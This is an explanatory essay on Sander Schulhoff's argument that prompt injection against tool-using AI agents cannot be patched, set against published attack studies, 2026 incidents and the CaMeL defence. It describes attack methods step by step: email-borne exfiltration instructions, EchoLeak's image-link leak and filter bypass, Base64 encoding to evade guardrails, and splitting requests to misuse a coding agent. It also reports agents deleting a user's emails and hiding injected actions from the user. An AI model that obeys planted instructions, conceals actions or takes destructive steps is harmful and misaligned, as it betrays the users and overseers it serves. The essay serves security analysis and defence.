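# Sander Schulhoff on the security risks of AI agents that use tools

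## Who is Sander Schulhoff, and why does he think prompt injection cannot be patched?

Sander Schulhoff is an AI researcher who studies adversarial robustness, which is how well an AI model, or a system that contains one, withstands deliberate attempts to trick it. He founded Learn Prompting, an educational site about writing instructions for AI models, and runs HackAPrompt, a series of competitions in which people try to make models misbehave. Since late 2025 he has argued publicly that nobody knows how to stop such tricks and that the products companies buy to stop them do not work. He worries mainly about agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by choosing and taking actions through tools. A tool is a function the model can call to act or fetch data, for example to send an email, open a web page or run code.

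Learn Prompting grew out of an English-class assignment. In a 2025 conference talk, *Prompt Engineering & AI Red Teaming*, Schulhoff says he had been researching deception in the board game Diplomacy, found GPT-3 useful for it, and could find very little written guidance on prompting the model. In 2023 he ran HackAPrompt, by his account the first competition of its kind, with sponsors including OpenAI, Scale and Hugging Face. Entrants produced about 600,000 attack prompts, which he released as an open dataset, and the accompanying paper won Best Theme Paper at EMNLP 2023, a leading conference on language processing. Of the prompts that had beaten GPT-3, 40% also beat GPT-4, so an attacker could practise on one model and reuse many of the successful prompts on the next.

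He also sells services in this field. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, the essay that sets out his case most fully, he advertises a live course that has taught more than 1,000 professionals, a self-paced version, a certification exam, and private red-teaming for companies (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). He also tells readers there that most companies get no value from the automated red-teaming and guardrails that other firms sell. A guardrail is a separate filter, usually another model, that blocks inputs or outputs it judges malicious. He recommends hiring an expert or retraining the security team instead, and points to his own course. This is a clear conflict of interest, but it matters less than it might because the strongest evidence for his view comes from a paper he wrote with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which the defences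 they broke included one of his own.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules when a user talks to it directly, without a developer's application in between. In a well-known example, the user asks a chatbot to play a grandmother telling a bedtime story that contains something the chatbot would normally refuse to explain.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model abandon the developer's or user's instructions and follow an attacker's. For example, a website might have a model write stories based on visitors' ideas. A visitor who tells the model to forget the story and do some maths homework has carried out a direct prompt injection if the model complies. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party places the text in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent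 Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks an agent to book a tutoring session. The booking tool's reply contains a planted instruction that the user may never see, and the agent follows it by recording a blood pressure and heart rate in a health-tracking tool.

Definitions of "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" vary. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call any attack by the user jailbreaking and use "prompt injection" only for attacks by a third party. By their definition, the homework trick is a jailbreak. The difference rarely matters for agents, because third-party attacks are the main concern there.

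### The bug and the brain

Schulhoff's slogan is "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." In his talk, he explains it by contrasting prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor types a fragment of a command instead of a name, the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command with a blank in it and sending the visitor's text separately, as data, so the database never runs that text as a command.

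A language model receives the developer's instruction, the user's request and the contents of a web page as text in one sequence. Whether it treats a given sentence as an instruction to follow or as content to process depends on its training. Developers can train it to make this distinction more reliably, but they cannot show that no wording will defeat that training. Testing gives only a degree of confidence, especially as the same prompt can produce different results on different runs. Schulhoff also thinks agents are harder to defend than chatbots, because it is easier to teach a model never to do something than to do it only sometimes. A developer can forbid help with bomb-making altogether, but an email assistant has to send some emails and refuse to send others.

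This argument is based on how the models work and supported by a long record of failed defences, but it isn't a proof. Schulhoff is speaking rhetorically, not citing measurements, when he says one can be 99.99% sure that a software bug is fixed and 99.99% sure that a model's flaw is still there. The argument also applies only to the model. The system around it might still limit the damage when the model is tricked, which is the idea behind CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google researchers that restricts what an agent can do with untrusted data.

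### The case against guardrails

Schulhoff argued that prompt injection cannot be patched in a December 2025 podcast interview for a wide audience, Lenny's Newsletter's *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*. He first argues that any prompt could be an attack, and he puts the number of possible prompts for GPT-5 at one followed by a million zeros. A filter that catches 99% of them still misses a practically infinite number, and no vendor can test enough prompts to verify the 99% figure.

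I doubt many statisticians would accept that last step.

A random sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. If 10 out of 1,000 randomly drawn attacks get through, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%, however many possible prompts there are. Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, so their number has little bearing on how often real attacks succeed. The 99% figure is misleading because attackers search for prompts that work instead of drawing them at random, and they can reuse the ones they find.

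His complaint about testing is therefore the better argument. Vendors usually run a fixed list of known attacks through the filter and count how many it stops. People wrote those attacks to beat other models, so a filter can score very well on them and still fail quickly against an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to how that filter behaves.

He adds that filters tend to be weaker than the models they protect. In his talk he describes a request written in Spanish and then encoded in Base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The input filter can't decode it and lets it through. The stronger main model decodes it and, as instructed, answers in Base64, which the output filter can't decode either. Filters as capable as the main model would narrow this gap, but they would add substantial expense and delay.

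His remaining argument is that guardrails do not even deter attackers. When he ran live competitions with guardrails in place, people kept trying and took only slightly longer. But those contestants were competing for prize money and could retry without penalty, so they are a poor guide to an attacker who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes and moves on. A filter may well stop that attacker. Schulhoff also says people in the industry have told him about fabricated statistics and filters that fail outside English, but these claims are hard to assess without names.

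### "The Attacker Moves Second"

The paper behind much of this is by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, with Schulhoff as one of the main contributors. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods they tuned to it. (The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim, though in the automated tests here it is the share of scenarios that the attacker eventually broke.)

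Their automated attackers all repeatedly propose a text, score the result and keep the best candidates. In the search version, one model writes variations on the planted text and a second model scores each from 1 to 10 based on how the target reacted, for up to 800 queries. In the reinforcement-learning version, the attacking model is also trained on its scores. A gradient-based version, which uses the target model's internal calculations to choose better words, was used against only one defence.

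| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training the model on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more; 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Above 80%; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

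The paper credits Schulhoff with Prompt Sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and cites a 2024 Learn Prompting page. Another defence, StruQ, trains a model to keep instructions and data apart, roughly as a database programmer does by leaving a blank in a query for user input. The attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested, often because it was disguised as a system-level instruction.

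The results vary by model. The filter results in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded in 56% of scenarios behind Model Armor and 49% behind PIGuard, against 75% with no defence. The filters therefore reduced successful attacks, but PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues, including Schulhoff, conclude that filters can block unsophisticated attacks and are a useful but limited part of a wider defence, which is a much milder claim than "guardrails do not work". They left out designs such as CaMeL because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios.

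The human attacks came from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants broke every challenge. Schulhoff said on Lenny's Podcast (*Sander Schulhoff 2.0*) that people broke all the defences in "maybe like 10 to 30 attempts", while automated systems needed a couple of orders of magnitude more. The paper confirms that people broke everything and collectively did better than the automated search attack, but it contradicts the speeds he quotes. On the 29 scenarios that both tried, people collectively reached a 100% success rate, with the best participant needing "as few as 50 queries", and the search reached 69% within 800. The best single person who tried all 29 managed 75%. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it took a median of between 13 and 46 queries depending on the defence, which is much closer to the figure he gave for humans.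 Most individual human submissions failed, and against GPT-5 behind MELON only between 1% and 2.5% of them worked.

### Did models become harder to trick in 2026?

In December 2025, Schulhoff predicted no significant progress on robustness in the next year. He explained in his essay that he saw no strong direction in defensive research and was unsure about the common hope that models will become harder to trick as they become more capable. A year later, his forecast looks too pessimistic for the best models and about right for many others.

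*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in late 2025 in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, adapting as they went. An attack counted only if it triggered a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, left no sign of it in the agent's reply. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at a 0.5% success rate, contestants succeeded against Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 target behaviours over some 12,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound, not a forecast of real attacks, because the attackers could see the conversation and knew the exact action to aim for.

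Gray Swan, which runs this arena, repeated it through August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Kurakin and colleagues write that by the autumn, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the arena worked on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. That is a large change for Gemini, since 45% of the attacks replayed in the earlier study had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Schulhoff distrusts this kind of test because it tries old attacks on new models.

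Kurakin and colleagues built a stronger attacker, a swarm of 16 agents that share notes and get up to 320 tries at each of 100 scenarios. When Gemini 4 Argon powered both the swarm and the target, the attack failed in 66% of scenarios, or 87% counting only the first 150 tries. Gemini 3.6 Flash held out in 1%. The closest earlier result is from the 2025 search attack, which succeeded 100% of the time against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a median of 13 queries. The scenarios differ, so the results can't be compared directly, but withstanding a much stronger attack in two-thirds of scenarios is significant progress. The test was probably harsher than real use because Google's defences outside the model were switched off and the planted goals were harmless, which gave the model no obvious danger to refuse.

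Attackers are improving too. When Argon's reasoning was hidden from the attacker, swarms driven by weaker models broke it in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 tries, while a swarm driven by Argon itself broke it in 13%.

In tests of browsing agents, prompt injection succeeds far more often when the attacker can adapt. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), fixed injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4% of tasks across seven models. With up to 64 adaptive attempts per task, success rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five. Many of those successes only corrupted the agent's answer. When the attacker needed the agent to change something in an application, the success rate was 8% against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5.

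Results in developers' own reports, known as system cards, are similarly uneven. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered that to 57.1%, which is still not secure. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described low failure rates for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content, which fits Schulhoff's view that agents are harder to secure.

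In the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. A critical review, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, finds the model and its safeguards less effective at blocking such attacks. Both can be true, because Anthropic also places Mythos 5 between two of its predecessors on coding and computer-use tests. For coding alone, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) cites figures from the card that put the success rate of adaptive attacks at 0.41% for Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario, and 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8.

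Schulhoff's doubt that greater capability makes models more resistant to attacks has held up better than his forecast. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a hard science test and its resistance, and thought that the developer's training methods mattered more. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, GPT-5 was compromised in 26.3% of attack runs and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano in 8.4%. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which all do well on standard capability tests, each resisted the Google swarm in 1 of 100 scenarios.

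## How do tools turn a tricked model into real harm, and has that harm arrived?

A tricked model can do only what its tools allow. According to Schulhoff on Lenny's Podcast, the first public prompt injection hit a Twitter chatbot that a company had set up to praise remote work. People got it to threaten the president, and the company eventually shut it down. That was embarrassing, but the bot could only post words. A tricked agent with access to someone's email or source code can cause them to lose data or money, and in December 2025 Schulhoff predicted that such losses would start within a year.

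Tricked models have begun to cause real harm, on a modest scale. The clearest case is an attack on the coding assistant Cline in January 2026. The much larger theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October involved an AI tool, but the published accounts do not show that anyone used prompt injection.

### The email assistant

The main example in Schulhoff's essay is a Gmail assistant of the kind Google might build. The user asks it to read the day's email and forward anything operational to their chief of staff. The attack needs little more than the user's email address:

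1. The attacker sends the user an email containing an instruction meant for the assistant. In the podcast version, it asks the assistant to copy the attacker in on whatever it is sending to anyone else.
2. The assistant opens the day's messages, including this one. The attacker's instruction is now in the same stream of text as the user's request.
3. If the model follows the instruction, it forwards the operational emails to the chief of staff and to the attacker.

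Permission to read email exposes the assistant to hostile text, since anyone can write to an inbox, and gives it access to data worth stealing. Permission to send email lets the attacker get that data out. An assistant that could only read might still give the user a misleading summary, but it couldn't mail anything to the attacker, and one that could only send would never open the attacker's message. This task needs both permissions, so removing either one would also remove the feature.

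Schulhoff points out that the planted text could contain instructions other than forwarding, such as writing a new email to a stranger or fetching profile information from the user's account.

The user may notice nothing because the assistant also does what they asked. The chief of staff gets the right emails, and the assistant can truthfully report that it forwarded them. The user would have to check the sent folder or read the attacker's message to spot the theft, which is the sort of work they use an assistant to avoid. The example is hypothetical, but attackers achieved this kind of concealment in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported.

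### Browsers, coding agents, ServiceNow and robots

An attacker can target a browser agent without contacting the victim, by putting malicious text on a web page and waiting for an agent to visit. The browser may already be logged in to the user's email and other accounts, so a tricked agent could steal a lot from them.

Schulhoff's example is Comet, an AI browser made by Perplexity, whose agent opened a web page containing malicious text and leaked the user's account data. By his account, Perplexity twice received a report of the problem and said it had fixed it, but the problem remained each time. He thinks the company couldn't have patched it without removing many of the browser's features. The failed fixes are consistent with that view, though companies also botch repairs to ordinary bugs. He also says that two coding tools, Cursor and Google's Antigravity, have had similar trouble. He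 wrote at the time that these problems "haven't occurred in the wild", so the Comet leak was a demonstration and had no victims.

Schulhoff imagined the coding-agent example in an earlier appearance on the same podcast, Lenny Rachitsky's *Sander Schulhoff* (2025). A developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web for help and finds a blog containing an instruction to write a virus into whatever code it is working on. The agent doesn't need permission to send anything, because it can already edit the code and the developer will distribute the result. A careful developer might catch the virus, but Schulhoff expects people to check less as they come to trust these tools.

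ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes, offers an assistant made up of several agents with different powers. A researcher instructed a seemingly harmless agent to call on more powerful ones, which could then change or delete database records and email the contents to outsiders, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. A company that checked each agent's permissions separately could easily have judged the first one safe, because the danger lay in what it could ask the others to do.

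When Rachitsky read this finding aloud on Lenny's Podcast, Schulhoff said it "might be the first instance I've heard of with actual damage". He was wrong, because the researcher was describing his own test, and the passage Rachitsky read mentions no customer who lost anything. Rachitsky said the finding had come out that day, so Schulhoff was probably reacting on the spot. He is more careful in his essay, where he writes that there had been no really damaging cases so far.

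The robot examples are also hypothetical. Schulhoff worries that someone could say something to a robot in the street that tricks it into punching a passer-by. He says people have already jailbroken robots that run on language models, but he gives no case of an injury. In his earlier version, a robot that has learned from human behaviour punches someone who gives it the middle finger, which would be a failure of training rather than a prompt injection.

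In December he did mention one real attack, in which a group got Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out a cyberattack. The group tricked it partly by splitting the job into requests that each looked legitimate. For example, an attacker might ask one session what software a website runs on, then tell a new session that the website is their own and ask how someone could hack it. The attackers were the agent's users and their targets were other people, so the attack shows that a tricked agent can do harm, but not that outsiders can turn one against its owner.

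### Why "sometimes" is harder than "never"

Schulhoff says his studies have found agents much easier to attack than chatbots. He says one of his advisers pointed out that it is easier to train a model never to do something than to do it only sometimes. An email assistant, for example, should help the user send messages unless "there's something weird going on", and it is hard to describe in advance everything that might be weird.

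In the Gmail example, the harmful action is forwarding an email, which is what the user asked for, and it is wrong only because the attacker requested it. Even an address outside the company isn't suspicious, because people often forward emails to their accountants and lawyers.

Applying a "never" rule here as well, such as never following an instruction that arrives in an email, would block requests that users often want the assistant to carry out. If a colleague emails to ask for a later meeting, an assistant that manages the calendar should probably move it. So the assistant has to guess which requests the user would approve of, and an attacker will write one that looks like those.

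The contrast is a matter of degree, since "never" rules also have unclear boundaries. A model that refused every question about dangerous bacteria would be useless to a hospital microbiologist. Schulhoff accepts that Anthropic has made weapons information much harder to get out of its Claude models by using filters called constitutional classifiers. These filters are a kind of guardrail, so their success is in tension with his view that guardrails don't work. He adds that people can still get past them in under an hour.

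### When did he expect the harm to come?

In June 2025, Schulhoff said prompt injection was "not quite at the place where it's an important problem", though very close. He thought most news stories about it were misleading. Attackers had breached some of the systems in those stories, but almost always because of poor conventional security rather than the AI.

By December he was more worried. Rachitsky read him a remark by Alex Komoroske, an earlier guest, that the only thing preventing a massive attack was "how early the adoption is, not because it's secured". Schulhoff said he completely agreed, and added that agents were often not capable enough to carry out a harmful task even after someone had tricked them. He expected both protections to weaken as agents improved and spread. He predicted that real-world harms would begin in the next year, and wrote in his essay that people would get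 hurt or lose money or data.

Schulhoff also raised a precedent against his own case, an attack that was possible but apparently not worth carrying out. Researchers showed years ago that tape on a stop sign could stop a self-driving car from recognising it, yet he knows of nobody who has done it for real. He thinks agents are different because the consequences of tricking them are immediate. Attackers can also make money by stealing through someone's agent, which they usually can't do by taping a stop sign.

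### What happened in 2026?

Agent adoption increased. OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and acts without waiting for a prompt. It came out in November 2025, and the security news site Krebs on Security (2026) described its rapid spread the following March. It is most useful when it can access everything, including the user's inbox, calendar, programs, browser and chat apps. James Wilson of the security show Risky Business said far too many people were installing it on personal devices without isolating it first.

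Some of the resulting danger did not involve tricking a model. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. Through a misconfigured page, an outsider could read every password and access key the agent used, copy months of private messages and alter what the owner saw. This was an ordinary configuration mistake, made worse by how much the agent could access. O'Reilly was describing what an attacker could do, not an actual theft. In the best-known OpenClaw mishap, the agent mass-deleted the emails of a safety director at Meta without any attacker being involved.

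The attack on Cline did have victims, and it began with prompt injection. Cline's developers had set up Claude to automatically sort the problem reports that people filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and each new one started a Claude session that received its title without a proper check for hostile content. According to Krebs on Security, which drew on an analysis by the security firm Grith, an attacker filed a report on 28 January whose title resembled a note about performance but included an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited several more vulnerabilities to get a malicious package into Cline's official update. Thousands of systems ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that had full access to the machine, installed without their owners' consent.

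This attack is close to the coding scenario Schulhoff had imagined, with a problem report in place of the blog. It came less than two months after his prediction. Krebs on Security gives no figure for stolen money or data, so the extent of the victims' losses is unclear. The injection was also only one step in the attack, which might have failed without the other vulnerabilities.

Other reports show people trying to inject prompts outside the laboratory. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. Neither finding shows that any agent made a payment, which would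 require the agent to follow the hidden text and have access to a wallet.

Besides criminals, a large company has also used prompt injection against AI agents. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud business had been sending agents prompts that asked for their operating instructions and for data from the machines they ran on. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said in December that it would stop. The report establishes that Alibaba tried to extract the data, but not how often it succeeded.

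The widely reported attacks of July 2026 were demonstrations. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four research teams that broke agents in four ways within about ten days. One team, at Manifold Security, showed that any extension in a user's browser could hijack Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent. Claude for Chrome waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it did not check that the click was real. Another extension could fake the click with six lines of code and have the agent read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold considered the flaw critical for users who had allowed the agent to act without asking. The flaw was a missing check, the kind of bug programmers can patch, and exploiting it did not require tricking the model with text. The agent's permissions made the bug much more serious.

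### Did prompt injection play a part in the Binance theft?

The Binance thieves took about $6.3 billion on 29 October, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). By early November, about $2.85 billion of that was frozen, and Binance said it was repaying customers. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, recounts the attack from Binance's own report. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for the exchange's wallets clicked on a malicious advert and installed a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September they put a second engineer through a fake job interview and had him download a coding assignment that contained malware.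 On 20 October they used his computer to get into an internal AI tool, which they then used to compromise the computers of two colleagues who worked on the wallets. Nine days later they used one colleague's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run the script that started the theft.

The AI tool therefore helped the attackers move from one employee's computer to two others. Constantin (2026) writes at the start of *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets, but the article's timeline matches Muncaster's.

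Neither account mentions prompt injection, and the attackers may not have needed it. They already controlled an employee's computer, so they could perhaps have used the tool as that employee would, without tricking the model. They could also have used it to plant instructions for the colleagues' agents. The accounts don't explain what the tool did, what it had access to or how the attackers got from it to the other machines. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which may mean the tool had too much access, but a company would probably do that after any break-in. Binance's review was still under way in early November.

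Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. The rest was conventional, including the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. The hack is much closer to what Schulhoff described in June 2025, when he attributed most incidents to poor conventional security, than to the attacks he warned about in December.

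The year's record also casts some doubt on Komoroske's explanation. If low adoption were all that prevented a massive attack, the spread of OpenClaw should have made one much more likely, yet none of the confirmed prompt injections here caused losses close to the scale of Binance. The best models have become harder to trick, and thieves may have little need to trick a model while fake job interviews still work on people. But there could be more victims than anyone has counted, because someone whose assistant quietly copies their email to a stranger may never find out.

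## What does he tell people who deploy agents to do?

Schulhoff advises people who deploy agents to assume that someone will trick the model. On Lenny's Podcast, he says a user can make an AI leak any data it can access and take any action available to it, in any order. Actions that are harmless alone can do damage in sequence, as when an agent looks up a customer's record and then sends an email. Whoever deploys the system should therefore ask what the worst sequence would be and whether the tools and permissions allow it. He connects this approach to AI control, a research field that studies how to get useful work out of a model while assuming it is malicious.

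He thinks most systems pass this test. Schulhoff writes in his essay that adversarial robustness won't be a concern in 99% of cases, which is probably a guess. He sorts systems roughly as follows:

| System | His advice |
|---|---|
| Chatbot that only answers questions | No special defence |
| Chatbot that searches documents | Correct permissions on the data |
| Agent that runs code | A sandbox, with no access to external data |
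| Agent that reads untrusted material and can act | Tight permissions, a design such as CaMeL, or no deployment |

A sandbox is an isolated environment where code can run without reaching other systems or data.

Schulhoff argues that a user who gets hate speech from a company's chatbot could have got the same from ChatGPT, or faked it by editing the web page in their own browser. He thinks actions that affect only that user are fine too, since the user can't hurt anyone else. This holds only if the bot doesn't search the internet and has no access to other people's data, and companies may be wrong about what they are running. Schulhoff praises a product from the security firm Repello that searches a company for AI systems. In his example, the head of security reports three chatbots, and the search finds 16 chatbots and five other AI systems.

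### MathGPT and the container

MathGPT was a website that solved maths problems written in plain English. It sent each problem to GPT-3 twice, once for the answer and once for a program to calculate it, then ran the program on the same server as the website. According to Schulhoff, someone asked for malicious code instead, and running it exposed the site's OpenAI key, the secret code the site used to pay for the model. The attacker reported the flaw responsibly.

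A security specialist who understood AI would have asked what happens if the model writes a hostile program. Schulhoff's fix is to run the program in a container, a kind of sandbox with its own files, and pass back only a cleaned-up result. With that, he says, "we're completely secure".

He is nearly right about MathGPT. The website needs the key to contact GPT-3, but a program that does arithmetic needs neither the key nor the internet, so its container can run without them. But if another container has network access, hostile code inside it can send out whatever it finds there, download more malware or probe the company's other machines. If the container holds a database password, the code can use that too. Coding agents often need both network access and passwords, because they download packages and log in to code repositories.

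The essay's advice is more careful than the podcast's because it adds the condition about external data. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", endorsed fuller advice in August 2026: run unattended coding agents in a container or similar sandbox, restrict their outgoing connections, monitor them, and keep login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. He was discussing a case in which Claude noticed that its machine had been compromised. The safety filter had let the malware start and then blocked Claude's command to stop it.

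### EchoLeak and document search

Schulhoff's essay says that document search raises "no adversarial robustness concern" as long as the data permissions are right. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak, made public six months earlier, is a good counterexample. Copilot could read only what the employee using it was entitled to read, and it could not send email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how data could get out anyway:

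1. The attacker emails an employee. The message reads like a request to a person, asking for confidential project files and adding that "for compliance" the answer should not mention this email. That wording gets it past Microsoft's prompt injection filter.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows its instructions.
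3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential data. Microsoft's software removes ordinary outside links but misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's screen tries to load the image automatically. Microsoft blocks images from unknown sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service that is on the approved list.

The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Researchers at Aim Labs found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it in May and said there was no evidence that attackers had used it.

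Copilot had no tool for sending data, but displaying an answer could send it. Schulhoff's podcast warning about systems exposed to untrusted data would have covered Copilot, but his advice on document search would not have. Relying on permissions alone is safe only if outsiders can't add documents or if the answers can't contact outside sites. Reddy and Gujral recommend both keeping outside email apart from internal files and tightening the rules on what an answer may load.

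### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is the main technical defence Schulhoff recommends for agents that read untrusted material and act on it. The 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* presents CaMeL, and Willison (2025) explains the paper and quotes it at length in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

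A "privileged" model receives the user's request but not the email. It plans the task by writing a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.

A second, "quarantined" model reads the email, which is untrusted data. This model has no tools and must return its answer in a fixed form, in this case an email address. An instruction hidden in the email can't make the model send anything, but it might make the model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. In 2023, Willison had proposed splitting the work between two models, and the CaMeL paper pointed out this weakness in his design.

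The software that runs the program tags each value to record where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Because the email is untrusted, any address extracted from it is untrusted too.

Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values passed to it and their tags, then allows or denies the call. If the reminder is about to go to an untrusted address, the system can refuse to send it or ask the user.

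The privileged model finishes the plan before any model reads the email. Untrusted data can therefore influence which of the plan's existing branches the program takes, but can't add a new one (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). This protection doesn't depend on any model recognising an attack.

### What Schulhoff got wrong

In both the essay and the podcast, Schulhoff described CaMeL as a much simpler system that looks at the request and decides which permissions the task needs. If the user wants a summary of today's email, the assistant gets permission to read but not to send, so a planted instruction to send something fails. If the user wants operational emails forwarded to the chief of staff, the assistant needs both permissions, and he said the attack would then work.

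On 10 February 2026 he added a note to the essay saying that this mischaracterised the original CaMeL and that the attack doesn't work against it. He said he hoped to amend the passage fully when he had time, but left the wrong explanation below the note. The podcast presumably reached many people who never saw the correction, though the episode's page on Lenny's Newsletter links to Willison's article, which describes the design correctly.

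With the real CaMeL, the plan for the forwarding task might look like this:

1. Fetch today's emails.
2. For each email, ask the quarantined model whether it is operational, yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, forward that email to the chief of staff, at the address in the user's contacts.

The attacker's email asks the assistant to copy the attacker in. The quarantined model reads this request but can only answer yes or no. Although the assistant has permission to read and to send, the theft fails because the plan sends only to one address, which comes from the contacts.

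The attacker still has some influence. They could get their own email classed as operational, so that the chief of staff receives a fraudulent invoice forwarded by the boss. If the plan gave the quarantined model the whole day's email at once, the attacker might also affect which other messages it selected. If the user had asked for a covering summary, the attacker might get false statements into it.

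Schulhoff came close to describing CaMeL's actual design when he suggested that permissions could in theory be narrower, such as "Can only send emails to X person". He thought this would make CaMeL too complicated for most engineering teams. He was wrong about what CaMeL can block, but his concern about its complexity has much more support.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo is a set of simulated tasks, such as banking and travel booking, for testing whether agents can do their work while under attack. The CaMeL paper says its design "effectively solves" AgentDojo. A survey, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), summarises the results as showing that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Later tests also find that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks, but measure a much lower share of completed tasks.

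*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL's released code with a rival defence on AgentDojo. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands, who also have a competing design, ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policies on and off. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), Zhang, Bertran and colleagues built their own test, in which the attacker corrupts the user's task instead of adding a new one. For example, a buyer in a dispute cites a false policy to claim a refund of $1,074.99 when the order record supports $899.99.

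| Test | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed in the comparison | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, AgentDojo | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw | 0 of 629 with CaMeL |
| Garby and colleagues, banking tasks | 37.5% with policies on | 66.7% and 70.8% with policies off, on two models | 0 of 588 with policies on, 5 of 622 with them off |
| Zhang and colleagues, corrupted tasks | 13.3% | 95.3% with no defence | 1.3% with CaMeL, 17.0% with no defence |

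Competitors have little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it can, and Zhang and colleagues had to write their own policies for it. But in all three tests, it stopped attacks and left many ordinary tasks undone.

The banking results suggest that the fixed plan provides most of the protection. With policies off, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, and turning them on roughly halved the number of completed tasks. However, Garby and colleagues point out that about two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool or file that the user's task would never require, so a fixed plan was bound to stop nearly all of those. Policies matter much more against attacks on a refund, because the plan already includes paying one and the attacker only has to change the amount.

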